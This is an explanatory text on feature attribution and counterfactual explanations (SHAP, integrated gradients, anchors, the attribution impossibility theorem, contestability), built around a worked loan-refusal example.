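LIME describes how the score changes around the applicant. Shapley values divide the 40-point difference between her score and the baseline among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. To find one employee's share, the company would compare the profit with and without that employee for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences.

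In the loan model, the players are the three inputs. Each input has either the refused applicant's value ("present") or the baseline's ("absent"), which gives eight combinations.

| Details taken from the refused applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Income | 45 |
| Debt | 45 |
| Missed payment | 45 |
| Income and debt | 35 |
| Income and missed payment | 35 |
| Debt and missed payment | 25 |
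| All three | 15 |

Changing income from 40 to 30 always costs 10 points. The cost of changing debt depends on what has changed already. It is 10 points if the missed payment is still absent and 20 if it is present, because the extra penalty then applies. A Shapley value is the average cost over all the orders in which the inputs could change. If v(S) is the score when the inputs in group S are present, n is the number of inputs and |S| is the size of the group, the value for input i is:

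φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of: |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. For debt, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only income, 1/6 when S contains only the missed payment, and 1/3 when S contains both. Debt's value is therefore 1/3 × (−10) + 1/6 × (−10) + 1/6 × (−20) + 1/3 × (−20) = −15. The missed payment also gets −15, income gets −10, and the three values add up to −40.

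The case for this formula rests on four axioms, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss for machine learning models:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Dummy: an input that makes no difference gets zero.
- Symmetry: inputs that play interchangeable roles get equal amounts.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two parts, each input's attribution is the sum of what it would get for each part.

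These axioms are enough to work out the loan example without the formula. Linearity lets us split the score into separate terms. The lower income, the higher debt and the missed payment each subtract 10 points through their own terms, and the dummy and efficiency axioms assign each of these amounts entirely to its input. The remaining 10-point penalty applies only when high debt and a missed payment occur together. Symmetry requires those two inputs to split it equally, so each ends up with −10 − 5 = −15.

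The equal split is a convention about fairness. The bank might reasonably say that the missed payment was the real offence and should bear the whole penalty. If the inputs always changed in the order income, debt, missed payment, their scores would be −10, −10 and −20, which also add up to −40. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee listed three properties that they said only Shapley values have. Sundararajan and Najmi correct this claim by pointing out that scores from a fixed order also have all three, so symmetry has to be a separate requirement.

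### How SHAP estimates them

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the best-known way of applying Shapley values to models. The main practical obstacle is that the number of combinations doubles with every added input, from 8 for three inputs to more than a billion for 30.

Analysts therefore estimate the values for most models. They can draw random orders and average the results, or use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model much as LIME does. Kernel SHAP codes each input as present or absent, and replaces LIME's closeness weights with weights that depend on how many inputs are present. It also forces the linear model to match the real scores when no inputs are present and when all are. In the loan example, the linear model must give exactly 55 with no inputs and 15 with all three, and the other six combinations count equally in the fit. The best fit gives the inputs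 weights of −10, −15 and −15, the same as the Shapley values.

That fit is still wrong by 5 points for four of the six combinations in between. Three numbers cannot represent a penalty that depends on two inputs together, no matter how well the analyst calculates them. With many inputs, the analyst has to use a sample of the combinations, which adds estimation error. *PolySHAP* (2026) reduces this error by including interactions between inputs in the regression, and reports more accurate estimates than Kernel SHAP.

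Attributions are easier to compute for some kinds of model. In a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Decision trees also have efficient exact methods. For realistic neural networks, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that researchers usually cannot check estimates, because computing the exact values takes too much computation. Their algorithm adapts techniques for proving facts about neural networks to produce guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each value. It can handle far more combinations than earlier exact methods, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

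### Why the baseline matters

Even an exact calculation depends on the baseline. The table shows the Shapley values for the same refused applicant against three baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10, no missed payment | 55 | −10 | −15 | −15 | −40 |
| Income 40, debt 10, one missed payment | 45 | −10 | −20 | 0 | −30 |
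| Income 0, debt 0, no missed payment | 20 | +30 | −20 | −15 | −5 |

Her income counts against her compared with someone who earns 40, and strongly in her favour compared with someone who earns nothing. All three rows are correct. An applicant who sees "income: +30" or "income: −10" cannot interpret the number without knowing which comparison it is based on.

Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in this flexibility. If a lender wants to draw attention to what an applicant can change, it can choose a baseline that matches her on everything else. The second row does this for the missed payment, which she cannot undo. The missed payment therefore gets a zero in that row, although she lost 20 points for it. A lender could hide an embarrassing input from its explanations in the same way, by comparing applicants with people who share it.

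Software often uses zero as the baseline, which can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with an input for gender. With a zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the two models make the same prediction for him. An average baseline avoids this problem, but the average of a yes-or-no input is a value that no person has.

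Analysts therefore often average over many baselines, such as a sample of past applicants. Chen and colleagues call the results marginal Shapley values. Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary person, but the choice of group still matters. The applicant may look poor compared with all applicants but typical for her age.

### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs raises a separate problem. Suppose the bank also records rent, but its model ignores it. Rent's marginal Shapley value is zero, because changing rent never changes the score. SHAP's original definition instead uses the score one would expect after learning some of the applicant's details. Chen and colleagues call the resulting values conditional Shapley values. Under this definition, rent can get a nonzero value, because people with low rents tend to have low incomes, so learning the rent changes the expected score.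 If rent revealed income perfectly, and neither was related to the other inputs, learning either one would have the same effect on the expected score. Income's −10 would then be split equally between income and rent, at −5 each.

Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index (BMI). The conditional values still gave BMI high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this could mislead someone checking a model for fairness. Even if a lender excluded a forbidden input, the explanation could make it look as if the model used it.

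But an investigator may be looking for this kind of connection. In the case against the student lender Earnest, a marginal attribution would include only the default rate at the applicant's college. A conditional one could give race a share if the investigator had data on race, and so point to the connection. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for finding out which inputs a model's calculation uses, and conditional values for finding out what information it depends on.

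Both versions have technical weaknesses. Marginal values mix details from different people, which can create applicants unlike any the model has seen, such as someone with an income of 30 and a rent of 60. The model's scores for these applicants may be meaningless but still affect the attribution. Conditional values avoid such unrealistic combinations but require knowing how the inputs are related, which is rarely clear from the data because very few people share an exact income, let alone an exact income and debt. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value is unique and the analyst insists on exact matches, any one detail identifies the applicant completely, so all inputs receive the same attribution whatever the model does. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models already trained on tables of data to estimate the missing relationships.

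Better estimates will not settle which of two strongly correlated inputs counted more. If income and rent carry nearly the same information, one training run might produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on rent. After retraining, the bank would have to either change its ranking of the inputs or keep one that is wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no complete ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable across retraining.

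### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients for neural networks. Software can quickly compute a network's gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls with each input at a given point. But the gradient at the case being explained can mislead. For example, if an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

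Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline b to the case x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. If f = xy, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (2, 3), then the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x is y, which equals 3α along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x gives x an attribution of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient with respect to y is x, which equals 2α and averages 1, so y gets 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions add up to 6, the full change in the output. The gradients at the case are 3 for x and 2 for y, which would make x seem more important.

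Shapley values also give 3 and 3 here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the case, so integrated gradients give it the whole change of 1. Shapley values give each input one half, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0 and whichever changes second raises it to 1. A lender that judges couples by the weaker of two credit records would face this choice between methods. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

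Integrated gradients also need a continuous function, and the loan model is not continuous. If we treat the missed payment as a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1, the formula gives −10 for income, −10 for debt and −15 for the missed payment, a total of −35. The missing 5 points come from the sudden drop in the score when debt passes 20, which a gradient does not capture. For the same reason, the method does not suit decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps.

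For neural networks, integrated gradients takes much less computation than Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation. The user still has to choose a baseline, which for images is often a black picture. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel in a scan always scores zero, even if the prediction depended on a dark spot there.

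Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a set of axioms singles out integrated gradients among methods of its type. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples, and supplies new sets of axioms that do single the method out. Each uniqueness result depends on its axioms, and people may have good reasons to accept different ones.

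### Different answers about the same refusal

The table shows the results side by side and adds a simple check, in which the analyst changes one of the applicant's details to the baseline's value and reruns the model.

| Question | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond near her case? (LIME, debts above 20) | +1 per thousand | −0.5 per thousand | −20 |
| How should the 40-point gap be divided? (Shapley values) | −10 | −15 | −15 |
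| How many points would she gain if only this detail matched the baseline? (direct query) | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Income has a positive slope because a higher income would help her, and a negative attribution because her income is lower than the baseline's. The single changes add up to 50 points, more than the gap of 40, because correcting either the debt or the missed payment removes the joint penalty, so the sum counts that gain twice. Dividing debt's Shapley value by the difference of 20 thousand gives −0.75 per thousand, which is not the slope at her case. None of the rows shows which changes would bring her to 50, as a counterfactual explanation is meant to do.

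It therefore makes little sense to ask which method is correct before deciding what one wants to know. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose that anyone who publishes attributions also report choices such as the baseline and how the analyst treated absent inputs. That would help auditors more than applicants, because few people could use a refusal letter with three numbers and a page of assumptions, even though it would be accurate.

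### The impossibility theorem

People often take a negative attribution to mean that lowering the input would help, or a zero to mean that the model ignores it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many methods, such readings can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers every method that is both "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline, or its average output if there are many baselines. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

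The reason for the failure is easiest to see with a single input. Completeness then leaves no freedom at all, because the only attribution must equal the whole difference between the two outputs. Imagine three banks that score people on income alone. All three give 45 points at an income of 30 and 55 points at an income of 40, so all three explain a score of 45 with "income: −10". But they treat incomes close to 30 differently:

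- At the first bank, the score rises by 1 point per thousand all the way from 30 to 40.
- At the second, it stays at 45 until income reaches 32 and then climbs to 55.
- At the third, it falls to 43 at an income of 32 and then climbs to 55.

A raise of 1 thousand would help the applicant at the first bank, make no difference at the second and hurt her at the third. The attribution depends only on the two endpoints, so she cannot tell from it which bank she is dealing with. The attribution can also be zero even though income matters near her case. This would happen if a bank's score rose by 1 point per thousand around an income of 30 thousand but came back down to 45 at 40 thousand.

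Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs. They construct models that depend on only one input near the case, and they can choose how the models behave there. By changing a model outside that area, they can then give the input any attribution. Linearity ensures that the other inputs do not interfere. So for any two kinds of local behaviour, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls, there are models of both kinds with the same attribution.

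The theorem treats this as a test in which a user looks at the attribution and applies any rule to decide which of two behaviours the model has. For each behaviour, the rule's guaranteed success rate is its rate on the least favourable model with that behaviour. Under the theorem, the two guaranteed rates can never add up to more than 1. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with a rate of 0.5 for each behaviour.

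The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the area the user is asking about, as it normally does, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough for the proof. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The theorem applies to exact SHAP values, so calculating them more precisely does not help.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: finding out whether small changes in an input affect the output at all, deciding whether to raise or lower an input (a limited form of recourse), and detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should have no bearing on the diagnosis. They point to a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the attributions alone could not establish this conclusion,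 though it does not show that the conclusion was false.

The theorem concerns worst cases, and models trained on real data may rarely behave like the third bank. But Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a very simple family of curves with one input, and found that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time on average. When they tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. These results suggest that the problem extends beyond worst cases, although eight datasets cannot show how often attributions mislead people in practice.

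### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then query the model about it. To learn whether a slightly higher income would help the refused applicant, an analyst can submit a single query, an otherwise identical application with an income of 31, without using any theory of fair division. The score rises from 15 to 16.

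Some tasks need many more queries. To check whether a model reacts to a watermark, an analyst would have to try many combinations of changes to the watermark's pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries can do this reliably if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, the model could react to a narrow range of values that every query missed. In their example, the watermark covers 10 pixels, and the analyst wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such a reaction more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works only for narrow questions.

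It also requires the ability to query the model. A bank can do this, and so can an auditor if the bank cooperates, but the refused applicant usually cannot and has to rely on whatever explanation the bank chooses to send her.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Despite the theorem, attributions are still valid for their original purpose. Shapley values, for example, do divide a 40-point gap fairly. The theorem also does not affect linear models, where the slope is the same everywhere and all the common methods identify it correctly.

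The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, because they describe the model near the case instead of dividing up a difference from a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient shows whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided that the change in the input is small enough. In their experiments, the local methods sometimes did much better than SHAP on tables of data, but no better than guessing on images. However, nobody may know how small the change must be. In the loan model, the slope of −0.5 for debt holds from 30 down to just above 20, but a reader can't tell from the slope alone where it stops holding.

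Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this dependence on background knowledge for tables of data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour of the model on other cases that the output alone would allow. By this standard, gradients are informative only if the user knows that the slope cannot change arbitrarily fast. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row can produce at most eight different outputs, so learning about one case restricts what the tree can do elsewhere. A tree of unlimited depth can have a separate output for every applicant. Collecting more explanations does not help, because such a tree can match any finite number of them and still give any output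 on the remaining cases.

Günther and colleagues stress that this is a low bar, since an explanation can be informative even if what it rules out is of no use to the person reading it. Their negative results concern only what a user can conclude with certainty, and leave open whether many explanations together could show that some behaviours are very unlikely.

The bank should therefore give information about the model along with an attribution, such as how complex the model is or how far a stated effect extends. The applicant would learn more from "Your debt lowered your score by 15 points" if the bank added that its model has only four terms and that the extra penalty starts at a debt of 20. But the bank would then have told her nearly the whole formula, and with a model this simple it could just as well tell her all of it.

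Günther and colleagues think that uninformative explanations can still help developers explore data and find faults, because an unjustified conclusion often does little harm in that work. A developer who sees a suspicious word such as "Posting" near the top of a list can remove it from the input and run the model again. An applicant cannot run the model and may spend a year changing the wrong thing.

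## Counterfactuals, rules and similar cases as explanations

The refused applicant could receive a correct attribution for every input and still not know what would have got her the loan. Other methods answer more directly by showing her a slightly different application that the bank would have approved, a rule that was enough for the refusal, or past cases like hers.

### The nearest approved application

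A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding one by optimisation. The analyst keeps the trained model's parameters fixed and adjusts the applicant's details, looking for the application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

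Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the altered application's score, y′ is the target score and d is the distance between the two applications. The weight λ sets how much missing the target matters, and the analyst raises it until the score is close enough.

In the loan model, the applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 30 (both in thousands) and one missed payment. She scores 15 and needs 50. Suppose the search may change only her income, and the distance is the size of that change. The best compromise is an income of 60 (score 45) when λ is 0.1, 64.5 (score 49.5) when λ is 1, and 64.95 when λ is 10. As λ increases, the result approaches 65, the income at which the bank would approve her.

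A search that is allowed to change every input can get stuck on a solution that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. In the loan model, the extra penalty disappears once debt falls to 20, but the slope at a debt of 30 does not reflect this. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. For a yes-or-no input such as the missed payment, the analyst can run the search once with each value.

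Many altered applications reach 50. An income of 65 is enough on its own, as is an income of 45 with no missed payment, or no debt with no missed payment. Which of these the applicant hears about depends on how distance is measured.

| How the bank measures distance | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Number of details changed | Income 65 |
| Each thousand counts as 1, and so does the missed payment | Income 45, no missed payment |
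| Changes in income and debt divided by their typical spread (5 and 20), missed payment counts as 1 | No debt, no missed payment |
| Each thousand counts as 1, and the missed payment cannot change | Income 50, debt 20 |

The third row uses the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice. It divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which describes how much people typically differ on that input, and adds up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs. But if most applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so someone has to choose that input's weight by hand.

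All four answers are true, but they would lead the applicant to do different things. A poor measure of distance can also produce impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unweighted distance, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even these changes counted as small.

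With the recommended measure, the search kept the grades the same and changed the exam scores. For the two Black students, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for the white students did not include a change of race. A counterfactual can therefore show that a protected characteristic mattered, but one that omits the characteristic does not show that it was irrelevant.

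Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers use almost the same optimisation as counterfactual methods to find tiny changes that switch an image's label. People can barely see these changes and so learn little from them, and the altered images seem to fall slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual has to describe a case that is possible as well as close to the original, and that researchers did not yet know how to ensure this for images.

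Many programs use shortcuts that find a close counterfactual but not necessarily the closest one. An applicant who gets the counterfactual "income 65" from such a program cannot conclude that an income of 60 would have failed. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals become informative about other cases if the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change with the input.

### Changes that are impossible or do not help

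Counterfactuals have become the standard way of offering recourse, but people can't always make the change that would alter the output. If the applicant really did miss a payment, she can't undo it, so the second and third rows of the table are useless to her as advice. The bank can avoid this by specifying which inputs the search must keep fixed.

It is harder to account for changes that affect each other. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites work by Karimi and colleagues, who point out that counterfactuals often treat inputs as independent when they are not. Income affects savings, for example. If a lender's model also rewards time spent with one employer, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more could lose points for the move. Karimi and colleagues would search for the least demanding action that still leads to approval after its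 side effects. This requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which Wachter and colleagues think would be extremely difficult to build and explain to laypeople. They also consider it unnecessary for some purposes, such as checking whether a recorded figure is wrong.

A change can also improve the score without making the person any more likely to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, trained a decision tree on German credit records and looked for the rejected applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree rejected this person's request to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382, though asking for slightly more money hardly makes someone a safer borrower. The example doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers let the tree grow without limit, and its accuracy was 68%.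 Since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks, calling everyone a good risk would have done slightly better.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that recourse should change both the decision and the underlying facts, so that the applicant gets the loan and then repays it. Advice that improves only the score harms the bank, and can also harm the borrower if she takes on a debt she cannot afford.

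The advice must also stay valid long enough for someone to follow it. A bank may replace its model while the applicant is still looking for a better-paid job. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve any applicant who meets the terms of the counterfactual they were given within a set period. This would give the lender a strong reason to avoid advice that raises the score but not the chance of repayment.

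### Rules that are enough for the output

Whereas a counterfactual describes a change that would alter the output, an anchor describes conditions under which the output almost always stays the same, even if the other inputs change. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors*, partly because readers cannot tell which other cases a list of local weights from LIME, their earlier method, applies to. An anchor applies only to cases that meet all its conditions, so its scope is explicit.

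The method judges a rule by two figures. Precision is the share of artificial cases meeting the rule that get the same output as the original case, and Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95%. Coverage is the share of all artificial cases to which the rule applies. The search looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
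2. Create candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the person, such as "has missed a payment" or "income below 40".
3. Generate artificial cases that meet each candidate rule, run them through the model and count how many get the same output. An algorithm directs most of the queries to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.
4. Keep the most precise candidates, 10 in the original experiments, and add another condition to each. Continue until no longer rule could have wider coverage than the best one found.

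For the refused applicant, the search might return the rule "income below 40 and a missed payment". This rule has perfect precision, because even someone without debt who meets both conditions would score less than 50. Unlike the four counterfactuals, the rule shows her that paying off her debt will not get her the loan while both conditions hold, but it does not show what would.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" if they were not very confident. In one task, the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After seeing one anchor, students made predictions for 43% of the new cases, all of them correct. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89%, of which about 68% were correct. The LIME group therefore got more cases right in total but also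 made many confident mistakes. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME. On the other tasks, anchors usually led to higher accuracy, and students used them faster.

Anchors work poorly for cases close to the model's decision boundary, where almost any change would alter the output. Ribeiro and colleagues show one such case, in which the rule for one man has nine conditions, including his age range, race, marital status and occupation, so few other people would meet it. *ReasonX* (2026) tested anchors and found that requiring higher precision also narrows a rule.

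The opposite problem arises when nearly everyone gets the same output. If a bank refuses 96% of applicants, a rule with no conditions already predicts refusal with 96% precision, so the search can stop there and return a blank explanation. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) reports that this often happened on a credit card dataset. The paper compares anchors with methods that use logic to prove that a rule holds for every possible input. Anchors were much shorter, averaging 1.24 conditions on an email dataset, but they lack such a proof.

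The main weakness of anchors is that they allow exceptions and depend on how the analyst generates the artificial cases, so two anchors can predict different outputs for the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on income, reoffending and loan data with four kinds of model, generated anchors for all the validation cases, and found conflicts in every combination of data and model. A refused loan applicant could cite one rule that predicts approval, while the bank cites another that predicts refusal.

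### Similar and influential cases

A bank could also explain a refusal by pointing to past borrowers. The simplest way is to choose a measure of distance, find the training cases closest to the applicant and show her what happened to them. If four of the five most similar borrowers defaulted, the refusal seems reasonable. This resembles how people argue from precedent, and following it takes little technical knowledge.

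But similar cases show what the data contain, not necessarily how the model used them. A model could refuse the applicant because of her postcode while the bank shows her borrowers with similar incomes and debts. Analysts can instead measure similarity by how the model represents each case internally. This is more closely tied to the model, but people may be unable to see why two cases count as similar. Showing real cases also raises privacy concerns. Freiesleben and colleagues think that comparing someone with the closest real people who received a different decision would be a reasonable way to check consistency, but they prefer artificial counterfactuals, partly to protect privacy.

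Influential cases are those that changed what the model learned. To measure a case's influence, the analyst removes it from the training data, retrains the model and compares the outputs. Suppose a very simple model estimates the applicant's chance of repaying at 40%, because 4 of 10 past borrowers who had missed a payment repaid. Removing one of the defaulters would raise the estimate to 4 out of 9, or 44%, while removing one of those who repaid would lower it to 3 out of 9, or 33%. Each borrower who repaid therefore had more influence on the estimate than each who defaulted.

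Retraining a large model once for every case would take too much computation. Analysts therefore use influence functions, which estimate from gradients how the parameters would shift if one case counted slightly less. The main weakness of these estimates is that they assume well-behaved training, which large neural networks often lack. Removing cases one at a time can also hide their joint effect. If a faulty record appears twice, deleting either copy may change little because the other remains. Influential cases are mainly useful to developers, who can correct a bad record and retrain the model. An applicant could use them only if she could show that a record about somebody else was wrong.

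### What makes a decision wrong

All these explanations could help someone contest a decision, but whether they help depends on what she has to prove. Recourse takes the decision as correct, while contestability starts from the possibility that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that technical researchers have neglected contestability because it lacked a clear formal definition. They begin by distinguishing two standards of correctness from the decision the bank actually makes:

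- A normatively correct decision matches the fact the bank cares about. It approves people who will repay and refuses people who will not.
- An epistemically correct decision matches the true probability of that fact, given the person's details. If the bank accepts applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%, it should approve everyone whose details really imply such a chance.
- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the details the bank has on file, either of which may be wrong.

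Suppose 85% of people with the applicant's exact details repay, but the model estimates 70% and the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect. It is still normatively correct if she would have defaulted, though nobody could have known that at the time. Both standards take the bank's goals and tolerance of risk as given, and don't assess whether those are fair.

Freiesleben and colleagues then set out four levels, from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest.

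| Level | What the person can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the fact itself | Relevant evidence that the bank left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her details imply | Equally good models that disagree, or wrong input values |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some case near hers | Counterfactuals or anchors that conflict with a sound intuition |
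| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some case near hers | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

To judge whether a decision is wrong, the reader has to compare its explanation with some idea of how decisions should work. Counterfactuals can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision, LIME weights with the intuition that more income should help, and anchors with the intuition that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if such an intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error on some case similar to the person's, not necessarily on the person's own.

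They illustrate this with a hypothetical model that has one input, a credit rating from 0 to 1 that exactly equals a person's chance of repaying. The bank wants to approve people rated above 0.5, but its faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75 instead. An applicant rated 0.2 is refused and learns that a rating just above 0.25 would have been enough. She reasonably objects that people so similar should be treated alike. The bank was right to refuse her, and the real error she has found is that the model approves people rated just above 0.25, whom the bank should also refuse.

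The other two methods also fail on this model. Near a rating of 0.6, the model's estimate falls as the rating rises, so LIME would give the rating a negative weight. The negative weight correctly shows that the estimates are wrong, but the decision to approve someone rated 0.6 is right. For an applicant rated 0.55, "approve anyone between 0.25 and 0.75" is a perfect anchor. That rule conflicts with the sound rule that people below 0.5 should be refused, but approving this applicant is also correct.

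Most models make errors somewhere, so finding an error in a similar case is weak evidence about a particular decision. The intuition that similar cases should receive the same decision can also be wrong. Two nearly identical applicants aged 17 and 18 may rightly receive different decisions, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

### Three stronger grounds

The first of the stronger grounds is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and these can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 approve her. Either 65 or 35 of them are wrong, depending on whether she should be approved, so a bank that picks one at random has at least a 35% chance of misjudging her. Freiesleben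 and colleagues prove that, for any split, the chance of error is at least the minority's share, provided that the bank has her details right. They propose that banks tell people how far the models disagree.

This ground is weaker than it appears, because the bound describes the risk before the bank picks a model. The applicant knows that her bank picked one of the 65 that refuse, and the bound does not measure how likely those 65 are to be wrong. It also cannot exceed 50%, because it equals the smaller of the two shares. The disagreement still gives her a good reason to ask why the bank relied on this model rather than one of the other 35, and to request a closer look at her case.

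Wrong input values give an applicant a stronger basis for contesting a refusal. If she proves that the bank's records about her are wrong, and the model would approve her with the correct values, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used about them and test a limited number of alternative inputs.

In the loan model, such a test could disappoint her. If the bank wrongly recorded the missed payment, correcting it removes both penalties and raises her score from 15 to 35, but she is still refused. The correction does lower the income she needs for approval from 65 to 45. If the bank had also recorded her income as 30 when it was really 45, correcting both errors would get her the loan.

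The third ground is evidence that the model did not use. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. A decision that was correct given the information on file may be wrong given the new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, adding evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. But banks rarely have a model that can process whatever evidence an applicant brings, so in practice a person has to judge it and the two sides have to negotiate.

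Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could be expensive and might expose business secrets. They reply that it may be questionable whether a decision-maker should automate its decisions at all if it cannot support people in contesting them.

### How useful counterfactuals remain

Huang and Grote are less dismissive of counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German borrower who should have asked for more money might be able to contest the decision, since such an odd result could justify a review. However, if most models make errors somewhere, reviewing every decision with an error nearby could mean reviewing many correct ones.

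Counterfactuals are most valuable in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, Huang and Grote think this can be enough for him to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Race need not be the smallest change that would have helped him. In their example, an applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he were white, but also if he had one more year of experience. An employer could truthfully mention only the experience and hide the role of race. Recourse and contesting a decision tend to need different counterfactuals, because recourse requires inputs people can change, while discrimination usually concerns inputs they can't.

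Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only their race or only their gender would not have changed the decision. With two such characteristics, there are three combinations of changes to check, and with five there are 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

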